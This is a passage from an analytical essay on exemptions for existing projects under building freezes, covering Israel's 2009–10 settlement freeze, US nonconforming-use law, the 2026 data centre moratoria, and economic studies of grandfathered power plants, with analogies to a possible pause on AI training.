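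Peace Now compared aerial photographs and counted 603 homes started in the first eight months of the freeze, against about 1,133 in a normal eight months. Only 141 were on the government's approved lists, which leaves 462 in breach of the order. (The summary of its report gives 492, apparently a mistake.) Builders in Modi'in Illit started 180 homes, although the government had approved 84. Peace Now concluded that the government was not enforcing the freeze, though by its own count starts had fallen by nearly half.

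Official statistics can't show how common violations were. According to Peace Now's director, Yariv Oppenheimer, Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics did not count illegal construction or modular housing. A home started in breach of the freeze was illegal, so the bureau's figures could fall almost to zero while violations continued.

### Whether builders rushed to start

The table gives the bureau's quarterly figures for housing starts. The 2009 figures come from *West Bank construction measures irrelevant if moratorium not continued* (Lazaroff, 2010), the 2010 figures from Lazaroff (2011), and the 2011 figures from another Lazaroff article published later that year.

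| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 342 | 327 | 442 | 762 |
| 2010 | 33 | 39 | 111 | 482 |
| 2011 | 305 | 302 | 105 | n/a |

The freeze began on 26 November 2009 and ended on 26 September 2010, so it covered almost all of the first three quarters of 2010. The bureau often revised its figures. It first reported no starts for January to March 2010, the only zero since its quarterly series began in 1989, and later changed this to 33.

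Builders appear to have rushed to start homes before the freeze. They started 762 in the last quarter of 2009, about twice the average of 370 in the previous three quarters, and probably started most of them in the eight weeks before the freeze. The US Embassy in Tel Aviv had already seen private starts jump in the third quarter, as settlers "rushed to begin construction so as to be grandfathered" into any agreement. Peace Now counted 800 starts over three months and gave the same explanation. The state told the High Court that "political sensitivities" had kept it from giving notice of the order (Glickman), but Israel and the United States had been discussing a freeze in public for months. Israel's exemption had no earlier qualifying date like the Montreal Protocol's, and depended only on whether a building's foundations were in place the day the freeze began.

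How much the rush offset the freeze depends on the normal rate of housing starts. If that rate was 370 a quarter, builders started about 390 extra homes in late 2009. The freeze held starts over the next three quarters to a total of 183 instead of about 1,110, so the rush offset roughly two fifths of the shortfall. If the normal rate was the 2008 rate of about 580 a quarter, the rush added only about 180 homes and offset about an eighth of the resulting shortfall.

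Neither year is a clean baseline. The housing minister said in August 2009 that the government had issued no tenders for West Bank building since taking office (The Forward's *Israeli Officials Reportedly Freeze Settlement Construction*), and the state funded only four starts in the third quarter (International Business Times' *Israel cut settlement spending in 2009*). The 2009 rate was therefore already low for political reasons. The bureau also could not separate December's starts from those of October and November. Its figures don't show which homes builders would have started that autumn anyway, or how many builders backdated their starts to pass the foundation test.

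### Whether exempt work kept construction going

The freeze barely showed in the number of homes completed while it lasted. Builders finished 967 homes in the first half of 2010, more than in the same period of 2009 (878) or 2008 (932). In 2010 as a whole, starts fell by about 62 per cent, from 1,963 to 737, while completions fell by 19 per cent, from 2,071 to 1,670, according to revised figures in The Jerusalem Post (2013). Completions were still higher than in 2008. They held steady in 2011 and fell by 24 per cent in 2012, roughly when homes not started in 2010 would have been ready.

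The number of exempt homes explains most of this. At the completion rates of 2009 and 2010, finishing 3,000 homes would take 17 to 22 months, and the freeze lasted ten. In August 2010 Peace Now found some 2,000 homes still under construction, most of them begun before the freeze, and wrote that there was "almost no freeze or even a visible slowdown" on the ground. That was a fair description of the building sites, but the stock of unfinished homes was shrinking. Oppenheimer cited official figures showing a 15 per cent drop in a single quarter. Construction could likewise continue throughout an AI pause that exempted data centres already being built, if finishing them took longer than the pause lasted.

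### After the freeze expired

Direct talks between Israel and the Palestinians began only in September 2010, weeks before the freeze ran out. The United States then offered Israel incentives to impose a new freeze, but did not succeed. When the original freeze ended, settlers held approved plans for 13,000 homes, of which at least 2,066 already had building permits or preparatory work on site, according to Peace Now figures published by Human Rights Watch.

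Peace Now argued that settlers made up for the ten-month freeze within six weeks of its end. It estimated that they would otherwise have started 1,574 homes during the freeze, and said they began "a similar number" afterwards (Seed Daily). Peace Now had counted 1,126 homes with foundations and another 523 where builders had only prepared the ground (The Jerusalem Post's *Peace Now* (2010)). Under the moratorium's stricter test, those 523 would not have counted as begun. The homes with foundations alone came to about 70 per cent of the 1,574.

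The official figures show a much smaller rebound, with 482 starts in the last three months of 2010. That seems too low, because the Associated Press counted 544 within weeks of the freeze's expiry by visiting 16 settlements and phoning about four dozen more (The Christian Science Monitor's *Pace of Israeli settlement construction four times faster than prior to freeze*). Peace Now reported 2,598 starts from October 2010 to July 2011, while the official total from October to the end of June was about 1,090.

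Peace Now later attributed such gaps between its count and the official one to illegal homes, mobile homes and differences in dating. Over 2013 and 2014 together, the two counts differed by only 11 per cent. After the freeze, Peace Now's count was more than twice the official one, and its explanation accounts for only part of that gap. Peace Now's *Settlement Activity since the End of the Moratorium* (2011) put the number of illegal homes under construction at 507 or more. Adding those to the official count would still leave it well below Peace Now's.

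According to official figures, housing starts in 2011 stayed well below their level before the freeze, but the freeze may not be the reason. Modi'in Illit and Beitar Illit accounted for 40 per cent of settlement starts in 2009 but had only three starts each in the first half of 2011. Settler leaders had been warning for two years that both towns were running out of permits. Starts recovered only in 2013, when builders began 2,159 homes in nine months, compared with 928 in the same months of 2012. By then the freeze had been over for more than two years, and Israel had held another election.

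## Existing uses in land-use law, and the data centre moratoria of 2026

When a town rezones a street for houses, a workshop already operating there legally becomes a lawful nonconforming use, which the town lets continue even though the new rules would forbid it. American courts have spent about a century deciding how far such a use may grow, when it ends, and how much of an unfinished project counts as existing. The same questions arose again in 2026, when state and local governments across the United States began pausing data centre construction.

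### How much an existing use may grow

Justice Baxter explained for the California Supreme Court in *Hansen Brothers Enterprises, Inc. v. Board of Supervisors* (1996) that zoning ordinances usually exempt existing uses because closing them at once would cause hardship and might be unconstitutional. But zoning is supposed to get rid of these uses eventually, so courts generally read the exemption narrowly. In California, the use has to stay similar to the original, and the owner can't enlarge it or move it to another part of the land. The owner also has to prove that the use existed when the rules changed.

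Courts usually treat extra structures as enlargement. One trailer park had 20 trailers when the zoning changed and 48 when its owners claimed a right to keep them all. The court called that a different use. In *County of San Diego v. McClurken* (1951), the owners of an industrial site replaced movable fuel tanks with four fixed ones, double the size of the largest old tank. Storage capacity rose more than fivefold. The California Supreme Court held that this would have been an unwarranted enlargement even if the new tanks had served the site's original business.

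Baxter gives the example of a grocery store in a growing neighbourhood, which may sell more goods to more people without losing its exemption. Baxter read the local ban on "enlarged or intensified" uses as allowing a "gradual and natural increase".

Pennsylvania has something closer to a natural growth clause. In *In re Gilfillan's Permit* (1927), its Supreme Court held that a zoning ordinance could not stop an existing business from expanding naturally to meet increased trade, unless the expansion harmed the public. *Silver v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1969) treated this as a constitutional right. But the right has limits. Baxter cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court found it unreasonable for a gravel business to have grown from an occasional truckload a day to as many as 30.

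### Quarries and the diminishing asset rule

A quarry uses up the land it works, so it has to expand beyond its old boundaries to keep operating. Most American courts that have considered this apply the diminishing asset rule, which lets the owner dig into new ground if, when the restriction took effect, there was objective evidence of a plan to mine it and not just a private hope. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld a limit that confined a gravel operation to 13 acres of a 53-acre parcel, because the operation covered only two to five acres even four years after the ordinance.

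Hansen Brothers, the company in the California case, dug gravel from a riverbed and occasionally quarried rock from the hillsides above it. After an upstream dam cut off the gravel, the company proposed to take 5 million cubic yards of rock from the hillside in Nevada County over a century. The county refused, relying on its 1954 zoning ordinance. Four of the seven justices sided with the company on the main points.

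How much growth the plan represented depended on whether it was compared with the hillside alone or with the whole business. The plan gave a range of 5,000 to 250,000 cubic yards a year. The hillside had averaged about 1,300, so even the low figure would nearly quadruple its output. The whole business, including the riverbed, had produced as much as 133,330 in a busy year, so the low figure meant no growth and the high one was a little under double. Baxter's opinion treated the whole business as the exempt use. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, thought this let the company revive an abandoned quarry. He quoted the trial court's finding that the plan would mean 120 truck trips a day, compared with one or two a year since 1986.

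But the company had shown rights over only about 32 of its 60 or more acres, because there was no proof that the other parcels, which it acquired after 1954, had belonged to the mine. A lower court also had to determine how far up the hill the owners had meant to dig in 1954.

Baxter also argues that without the rule, a mining company would have to start digging everywhere at once, in case a later zoning change stopped it from mining the rest of its land. Israeli builders had a similar incentive in 2009, when only a poured foundation protected a project. But the rule is specific to extraction. A data centre doesn't use up its land, so an owner who has kept an empty hall in reserve would probably struggle to claim the right to fill it with chips.

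### Abandonment and compulsory phase-out

An owner can lose an exemption by stopping the exempt use. Under Nevada County's ordinance, a nonconforming use ended if it was discontinued for 180 days. The hillside quarry had sometimes stood idle for up to three years, but the court looked at the whole business, which had never stopped. States disagree about whether idleness alone ends the exemption or the owner must also intend to give up the use. In *City of University Place v. McGuire*, Washington's Supreme Court adopted the diminishing asset rule and found no abandonment of a 1.4-acre knoll. The knoll was once part of an 80-acre site that its owner had mined gradually since the 1940s.

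An abandonment rule that ended a data centre's exemption after six months without power would give its owner a reason to keep the chips running during a pause on AI. That would work against any agreement that relied on owners switching chips off voluntarily.

Governments can also set an end date for existing uses. A 1955 ordinance in Monterey County, California, gave owners five years to remove existing billboards from districts where they were prohibited. The California Supreme Court noted in 1970 that an earlier appeal had upheld this requirement except in districts the county had not classified. Such periods are usually meant to give owners enough time to recover their investment. The period could be much shorter for chips, which go out of date quickly, than for the buildings that house them.

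### When an unfinished project counts

California protects an owner who has a permit and, relying on it in good faith, does substantial work and takes on substantial liabilities. Lawyers call this protection a vested right. In the leading case, *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), Avco had spent more than $2 million on grading and other preparation of coastal land but had no building permits when a new coastal law took effect. The California Supreme Court held that the company needed approval under the new law. San Bernardino County describes a similar state test for mines, under which money spent on obtaining the permit doesn't count.

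Washington State protects projects much earlier. A developer who files a complete application for a building permit is entitled to a decision under the rules in force that day, even if the council later changes them. A complete application is easier to verify than "substantial work", and developers don't have to start construction just to secure their position. But filing an application is cheaper than building, so an expected freeze could set off a rush like the one for New York's taxi licences.

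Owners who get no exemption may ask for compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that a temporary building freeze around Lake Tahoe had taken their property. Two successive moratoria had lasted 32 months while the agency wrote a plan. The US Supreme Court held that a temporary freeze does not automatically entitle owners to compensation. Courts must weigh the circumstances, including the length of the freeze and the owner's financial loss, and the justices thought that a freeze of more than a year deserved special scepticism. The ruling concerns the federal Constitution, so a developer may still have a claim under state law.

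### The Sanders bill

The broadest proposal for data centres is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. By late July it had gained "relatively little traction", according to the think tank Brookings's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The bill lapses unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027.

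A site can qualify under the bill in two ways, though summaries often mention only the threshold of 20 megawatts (MW). The first is to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is to have a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, plus either liquid cooling or racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts, both of which are common in centres built for AI. So a 15 MW site that trains models could be covered, while a 30 MW site of ordinary air-cooled servers might not be. The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing a project into smaller buildings.

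For these sites, the bill bans the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" centres. Such work may not "commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law, so a company with a half-finished building would have to stop. Unlike the Israeli freeze and the Montreal Protocol, Sanders's bill has no exemption for unfinished work. It also offers no compensation.

The ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release and protection against higher electricity bills. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

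Existing centres could keep operating, however. The bill restricts building work and leaves companies free to train models on the chips they already have.

#### Whether new chips are an upgrade

The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If an owner replaces old chips with faster ones in the same racks, the building, power supply and cooling might all stay the same.

This could fairly be called an upgrade. The bill defines a data centre to include its equipment and "other stationary items, such as server racks", so the ban covers more than the building and its wiring. In ordinary speech, replacing a slow processor with a fast one is an upgrade. The tank case supports the same reading, since the owners had replaced old equipment with larger equipment of the same general kind.

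On the other side, the bill's title and the heading of its main section refer only to construction of new data centres. Its conditions for centres "built or upgraded" after the moratorium include community approval, apprenticeships and prevailing wages, which suit building projects better than installing a new server. An owner could also argue that the data centre, like the grocery store, was only doing more business on the same premises.

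A court would probably treat replacing thousands of chips with much faster ones as an upgrade, and replacing a failed chip with an identical one as a repair. It is less clear how a court would treat the common case in which a chip fails, the manufacturer no longer makes that model, and the only replacement is faster. The SALT negotiators set a numerical limit on how far a missile silo could grow. A similar limit on computing speed would settle most of these cases. An owner could replace any chip, provided the site's total computing speed stayed at or below its level on the cut-off date.

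The bill also bans exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. With this ban and a freeze on new American centres, existing American centres would be one of the few large markets left for new chips. If swapping in new chips didn't count as an upgrade, the bill could speed up the replacement of old ones.

#### Inspection

The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines. It requires quarterly public reports on each centre's energy, water, noise, emissions and jobs, among other things, but not on the number or type of its chips or the share of its computing used for training. Inspectors could presumably ask for those figures when they investigated a suspected upgrade. But they would have trouble proving an upgrade without a record of what each site contained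 when the freeze began, similar to Israel's aerial photographs of the settlements.

### The New York order and the bill beside it

New York became the first state to impose a pause. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which covers facilities that use or can use 50 MW or more, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order requires the state's environmental department to set aside certain permit applications for new centres or expansions while another agency studies their effects, but it doesn't ban construction. The pause lasts one year, according to WilmerHale.

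The pause exempts applications that the department had already declared complete and does not affect permits from local governments, according to another law firm, DLA Piper, in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). This resembles Washington's rule, except that New York's depends on the department's decision, so a developer could lose protection because officials were slow. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for research. That makes sense for a university, but a pause on AI would need a narrower exemption, since AI companies could describe much of their training as research.

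The state legislature had passed its own bill on 4 June. It would stop permits for a year for centres of 20 MW or more, but exempt projects that had begun construction by the day it took effect, along with modifications and renewals of existing approvals (Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026)). On 2 September the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision (Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026)), and she appears not to have acted on it since. The narrower order was therefore the one in force in December.

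The table shows how the Sanders bill and the two New York measures would apply to five hypothetical AI data centres in New York. The New York columns are based on the law firms' summaries.

| Project | Sanders bill | New York order | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW, half built, all permits issued | Must stop | Continues | Continues |
| 60 MW, state application complete, not begun | Can't start | Application proceeds | No permit for a year |
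| 60 MW, begun under a local permit, state application incomplete | Must stop | State permit waits | Continues |
| 30 MW, no application yet | Can't start | Not covered | No permit for a year |
| New chips in an existing 60 MW centre, no new permit needed | Unclear | Continues | Continues |

The choice of test in the second and third rows matters because the order favours developers whose paperwork is complete, while the bill favours those who have started digging.

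Another part of the New York bill distinguishes small changes from large ones. It would require an existing large centre that adds at least 20 MW of load to pay for benefits to the host community, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. This is a clear rule for modifications, but it is based on electricity, so an owner could install faster chips without reaching the threshold.

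Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the freeze never took effect. Brookings reports that the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong community support. She would apparently have signed the bill if it had exempted that project.

### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals until the audit was complete. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to hold permits too. Centres that generate their own electricity from gas might have avoided a pause on connections alone, but they generally need air permits.

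Environmental groups noticed in October that the regulator was still clearing some construction permits for data centres during the second pause, according to a Texas Tribune story in La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. The system had evidently been approving applications that the governor had told the regulator to hold.

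In mid-November the regulator resumed normal reviews, after the grid operator told it that it had received the information for the audit. By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January (CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*). The regulator quickly issued at least one permit, for a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid operator had answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects and planned to report its findings on 10 December, so the audit behind the August halt on connections was still unpublished at the start of the month.

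Developers in Texas therefore had about two months between one pause and a promised second one. Arizona had a similar gap before its budget's three-year suspension of tax breaks for new data centres took effect. In that time, a state agency approved 107 applications for the tax breaks, according to the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, whom Boan quotes in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. Mayes wants a moratorium, and her figure doesn't show how many of those applications would have been approved anyway.

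New Mexico may adopt the next moratorium. Its incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large-scale projects on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2 December 2026). Some politicians who supported Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now also support a moratorium. The drafters will have to say whether Project Jupiter and its later phases count as new.

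### Local moratoria and the lawsuits against them

At least 100 local governments had approved data centre moratoria by July 2026, according to Brookings. In November, Mooresville, North Carolina, paused new applications for 12 months. Another 56 municipalities in the state already had moratoria, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). A pause on new applications normally does not affect those already filed.

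By contrast, Oldham County, Kentucky, dropped a proposed exemption for applications already filed from the final version of its moratorium. As a result, a developer that had applied to build a 100 MW centre, twice the size of New York's threshold, gave up the project (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026)).

Other developers have sued. In Chatham County, North Carolina, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW centre after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the land could be used for one. It claims a vested right under state law. In California, spending alone would not establish that right, as it did not for Avco, and the outcome would depend on what kind of permit ECO TIP West held.

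The developer in Imperial County, California, which wants to build what would be the state's largest data centre, has challenged the county's power to impose the moratorium. The county used an emergency ordinance, which requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues that local opposition is not such a threat. At a hearing on 28 July 2026, the latest step WilmerHale reports, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified the moratorium. If the developer's argument succeeds, the moratorium could end for every project in the county, including ones that nobody has started.

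A lawsuit can also end a moratorium before any court rules. After Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt one, a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. These early cases suggest that small governments acting in a hurry are easy to challenge, but they don't show that moratoria are unlawful in general.

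Local freezes can also move a project instead of stopping it. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* gives the example of an xAI project that moved across the state line into Mississippi after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee. The institute therefore recommends state and national measures. It also notes that some local rules ban expanding existing centres as well as building new ones.

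### Why a limit on buildings is not a limit on training

Even under a national ban on new data centres, companies could train larger models by doing more training in existing centres. Suppose a centre spends 30 per cent of its computing on training and the rest on serving customers. If its owner raises the share for training to 60 per cent, training doubles. If the owner then installs chips that do twice as much work per watt, it doubles again. The centre would do four times as much training in the same building with the same electricity supply. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this gap by restricting training itself.

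Thresholds leave another gap, since a centre below the limit can still train large models. Suppose an H100 chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A new centre just under New York's 50 MW threshold could hold about 33,000 of them and, at full rated speed, repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about a day and a half. Some local rules use floor area instead, which is an even poorer measure of computing capacity. Groton, Connecticut, for example, bans data centres larger than 12,500 square feet.

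Land-use law requires a nonconforming use to stay similar in purpose as well as in size, a requirement the 2026 measures lack. In the fuel tank case, the court objected partly because the new tanks supplied service stations instead of the industrial site. A moratorium could treat a switch from serving customers to training new models as a new use, if inspectors could tell the two apart.

Limits on building may still slow AI development if they last long enough. In May 2026, requests for grid connections in New York alone totalled nearly 12 gigawatts, or nearly 120 of the 100 MW centres in the example, though developers often drop such projects. A national freeze would block much of that planned growth. It would affect training only gradually, as companies used up the spare capacity in existing centres and ran out of older chips to replace.

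## Economic theory and measured effects of exempting existing plants

Economists study how an exemption changes what owners build and how long they keep it, whereas land-use courts treat it mainly as a question of fairness to the owner. Economists have studied these effects most closely in American air pollution law, which has regulated new power plants more strictly than old ones since the 1970s.

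### Relief and the incentive to look ahead

The main case against exemptions comes from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the risk of a legal change is much like other business risks, which governments normally leave owners to bear. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, uses floods as an example. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much beside rivers because they keep the profits from dry years while taxpayers cover their flood losses. Similarly, a company that expects an exemption will invest too much in a product that might turn out to be dangerous.

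Kaplow thinks the reliance argument is circular. Owners know that laws change, so what they can reasonably rely on depends on the relief the government usually gives. He adds that owners who dislike the risk can buy insurance, and that a large company's shareholders can spread their money across many firms. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, because a new law causes many policyholders losses at once. He concludes that governments should often soften legal changes. An insurer of AI companies would have this problem, since a pause would hit most of its customers on the same day.

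Kaplow's argument assumes that the new law is good. If the law is a mistake, relief that weakens it does some good, so people who think an AI pause is unnecessary have less reason to object to generous exemptions.

Kaplow also ranks the forms of relief. Paying owners to stop at least ends the harmful activity, while an exemption lets existing producers continue and a delay also gives new producers time to join them. If drafters want to soften a law, applying 90 per cent of it at once is usually better than applying all of it late, because the last 10 per cent of strictness tends to achieve the least. An exemption can leave owners better off than before the law, because the law keeps out new competitors. The owners of exempt chips could gain if a pause made computing scarce.

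### When an exemption saves money

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell defends some exemptions. He considers a factory with a five-year-old smoke scrubber when a better and cheaper model comes out. A new factory should install the new model. The old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber that prevents only the pollution its first one misses. If that extra benefit is smaller than the cost, the government should let the factory keep its old scrubber.

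This applies only to durable precautions. A driver who obeyed last year's speed limit made no lasting investment in doing so, and can obey a lower limit as easily as anyone else.

In Shavell's main example, an existing safety device leaves a 7 per cent chance of an accident. If an accident would cost $700,000, the best new device costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5 per cent. That prevents $14,000 of expected harm, so replacing the existing device is not worthwhile. If an accident would cost $900,000, the best new device costs $22,000 and cuts the chance to 4 per cent, which prevents $27,000 of expected harm and makes replacement worthwhile. The table shows how other costs change the answer.

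| Situation | Net cost of switching | Expected harm prevented | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 accident | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | No |
| The same, but the old device can be sold for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| $900,000 accident | $22,000 | $27,000 | No |
| The same, plus $8,000 of disruption | $30,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
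| The same, but a renovation cuts the disruption to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | No |

The row on resale matters for AI because a chip barred from training models can still run them for customers, so its owner loses only part of the chip's value by complying. A half-finished training run may be worth very little in any other use, which gives it a stronger case for exemption under Shavell's test. But the test also includes the harm prevented, which could easily outweigh the developer's loss if finishing the run would produce a dangerous model.

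### An exemption that owners foresee

Suppose a filter costs $20 million in a new plant and $50 million in an existing one, where the owner has to halt production and rebuild. The filter prevents $40 million of harm over the plant's life. It is therefore worth installing in a new plant but not in an existing one, where it costs $10 million more than the harm it prevents. Exempting 100 existing plants saves a net $1 billion.

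Now suppose owners learn a year in advance that any plant built before the cut-off will be exempt. An owner who brings a project forward and leaves out the filter saves $20 million but causes $40 million of harm, so society loses $20 million. If 50 owners do this, their projects cancel out the $1 billion that the exemption saves. If 80 do, the exemption leaves society $600 million worse off than a rule that made everyone refit.

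Without the exemption, owners who expected the rule would fit filters from the start, because that costs $20 million and refitting later costs $50 million. They would do so even if they thought the rule had only a 50 per cent chance of passing, since the expected cost of refitting would be $25 million. If they expected an exemption, they would have no reason to fit a filter, however likely the rule was.

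An early cut-off date, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would save the $1 billion without rewarding a rush to build. But governments may struggle to keep to it. Once the rushed plants are built, refitting each one would still cost $10 million more than the refit is worth, so officials will be tempted to exempt them too. Kaplow warns that when a government repeatedly departs from the policy it promised, people come to expect what it actually does.

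Shavell answers Kaplow by distinguishing two kinds of rule. When owners pay for the harm they cause, through liability or a tax, he agrees that exemptions are a mistake, because owners already weigh the cost of refitting against the harm. Under a government standard, however, the owner of an old plant had to meet the standard in force when it was built and could not choose to leave out the filter. Regulators who foresee stricter rules can set a higher standard from the start.

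This reply is weaker where there was no earlier standard, as in the filter example. Shavell accepts that only the extra cost of changing an existing plant can then justify an exemption. A pause on AI would mostly be a case without an earlier standard, since it would restrict chips and training runs whose size no rule had limited before. Kaplow's concern about anticipation therefore applies to it almost in full.

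### New Source Review

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants and exempted those already built. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme for new and substantially altered plants. According to *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005), anyone building a large source of pollution must first get a permit and keep emissions as low as the best available control technology would. In areas with poor air, the builder must also offset the new emissions with cuts elsewhere.

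The magazine Regulation (2006) gives the reasons for the 1977 exemption. Supporters thought it unfair to change the rules for plants that were already built, and controls were cheaper to install during construction. Many also expected the old plants to close soon.

An existing plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification" that significantly increases emissions, but "routine maintenance" doesn't count. Officials and courts have struggled to tell the two apart. In 1999 the government began enforcement actions against several electricity companies, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as maintenance. One federal court asked whether the work was routine in the industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a test based on whether the work cost more than 20 per cent of the capital cost of replacement, but a court struck it down in 2006.

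The emissions test can also penalise an upgrade that makes a plant cleaner per unit of electricity. If an owner improves a boiler so that it burns less coal per unit, the plant becomes cheaper to run and may operate for more hours. Its total emissions can then rise, and the plant may lose its exemption.

The dispute over how to measure an increase in emissions reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Rabinowitsh says in *Bringing New Source Review Back* that the case forced the justices to act as arbiters of clean air policy. Duke Energy had replaced boiler parts so that its plants could run longer, and argued that emissions had not increased because the hourly rate was the same. The Court allowed the EPA to count annual totals instead. Regulators writing a modification rule for data centres would face the same choice, because a centre can do more computing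 in a year without increasing its top speed.

Shavell criticises the test for a different reason. It lets an owner renovate a plant completely and keep the exemption as long as emissions don't rise, even though a renovation is often the cheapest time to install controls, because the plant is already shut and the engineers are on site. A spending threshold has a drawback too. In Shavell's model, some owners who would otherwise have invested more stop exactly at the threshold to stay exempt.

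The Bush administration loosened the test in the 2000s so that owners could modernise old plants more freely. Nash and Revesz (2007) concede in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that this allowed some useful improvements, but they argue that it discouraged others and that fairness can't justify an unlimited exemption. Shavell also objects to the lack of an end date, since old plants become more expensive to maintain while new controls become more effective. He is more accepting of permanent exemptions in zoning, because moving a house back from the road never gets much cheaper.

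### How long exempt plants ran, and what they emitted

Stavins describes a model in which a machine's upkeep gets more expensive with age, and the owner scraps it once upkeep costs as much as the machine earns. If a machine earns $100,000 a year, and upkeep costs $10,000 in the first year and $10,000 more each year after that, the owner scraps it after ten years. If a strict pollution standard makes new machines more expensive, fewer companies buy them, output falls and prices rise. If the old machine now earns $130,000 a year, the owner keeps it for 13 years. If it is also dirtier than a new one, the standard can increase pollution for a time.

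The studies mostly confirm that owners delay replacement. Stavins reports that Maloney and Brady (1988) found less investment in new power plants where air regulation was stricter, after allowing for other influences. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that environmental regulation made power plants more than 22 per cent older on average between 1969 and 1983. In other industries, Becker and Henderson (2000) used data from 1963 to 1992 and found that New Source Review reduced openings of new plants and kept old ones in business.

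*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used differences between states' sulphur dioxide rules and found that the gap between old and new standards made owners less likely to retire exempt boilers.

There is less agreement about pollution. Maloney and Brady concluded that the delay had harmed the environment, while Nelson and colleagues mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. Stavins suggests a possible reason is that coal plants became more fuel-efficient through the 1960s but not in the 1970s, so a plant from 1965 may have been no dirtier than its replacement would have been.

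Heutel (2010), in *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy*, modeled owners' decisions using data on individual boilers, then simulated stricter standards for new plants. In the simulation, companies built fewer boilers, as the theory predicts, but emissions did not rise. The simple theory assumes that new plants are cleaner than old ones, but too many in the simulation were not, because many of the boilers that companies no longer built would have burned coal, which is dirtier than oil or gas.

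Strict standards can also change how owners use existing plants. Scrubbers are expensive to run, and Stanton (1993), which Stavins also reviews, found that utilities used their older plants more and their new plants with scrubbers less. This shift offset some of the benefit of the new equipment.

The modification test probably discouraged some investment in old plants, but the claim that it made them run badly has little support here. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, set out the concern that exempt plants would stay in service longer or run more intensively. A related paper, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, finds some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending at exempt plants, but no discernible effect on their operation.

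The effect on pollution is clearer for cars because they wear out sooner. Gruenspecht (1982), also reviewed by Stavins, estimated that the strict 1981 emissions standards for new cars reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years and led people to keep older, dirtier cars for longer. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 per cent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 per cent lower than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 per cent lower. These figures are only as reliable as the underlying estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

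### Fishing boats and engine power

A freeze can also lead owners to enlarge what they already have. Fishing is the usual example. Governments have often tried to protect fish by issuing no new boat licences while letting existing boats continue. Each licence holder then has a reason to buy a bigger engine, because a faster boat catches fish that would otherwise go to someone else.

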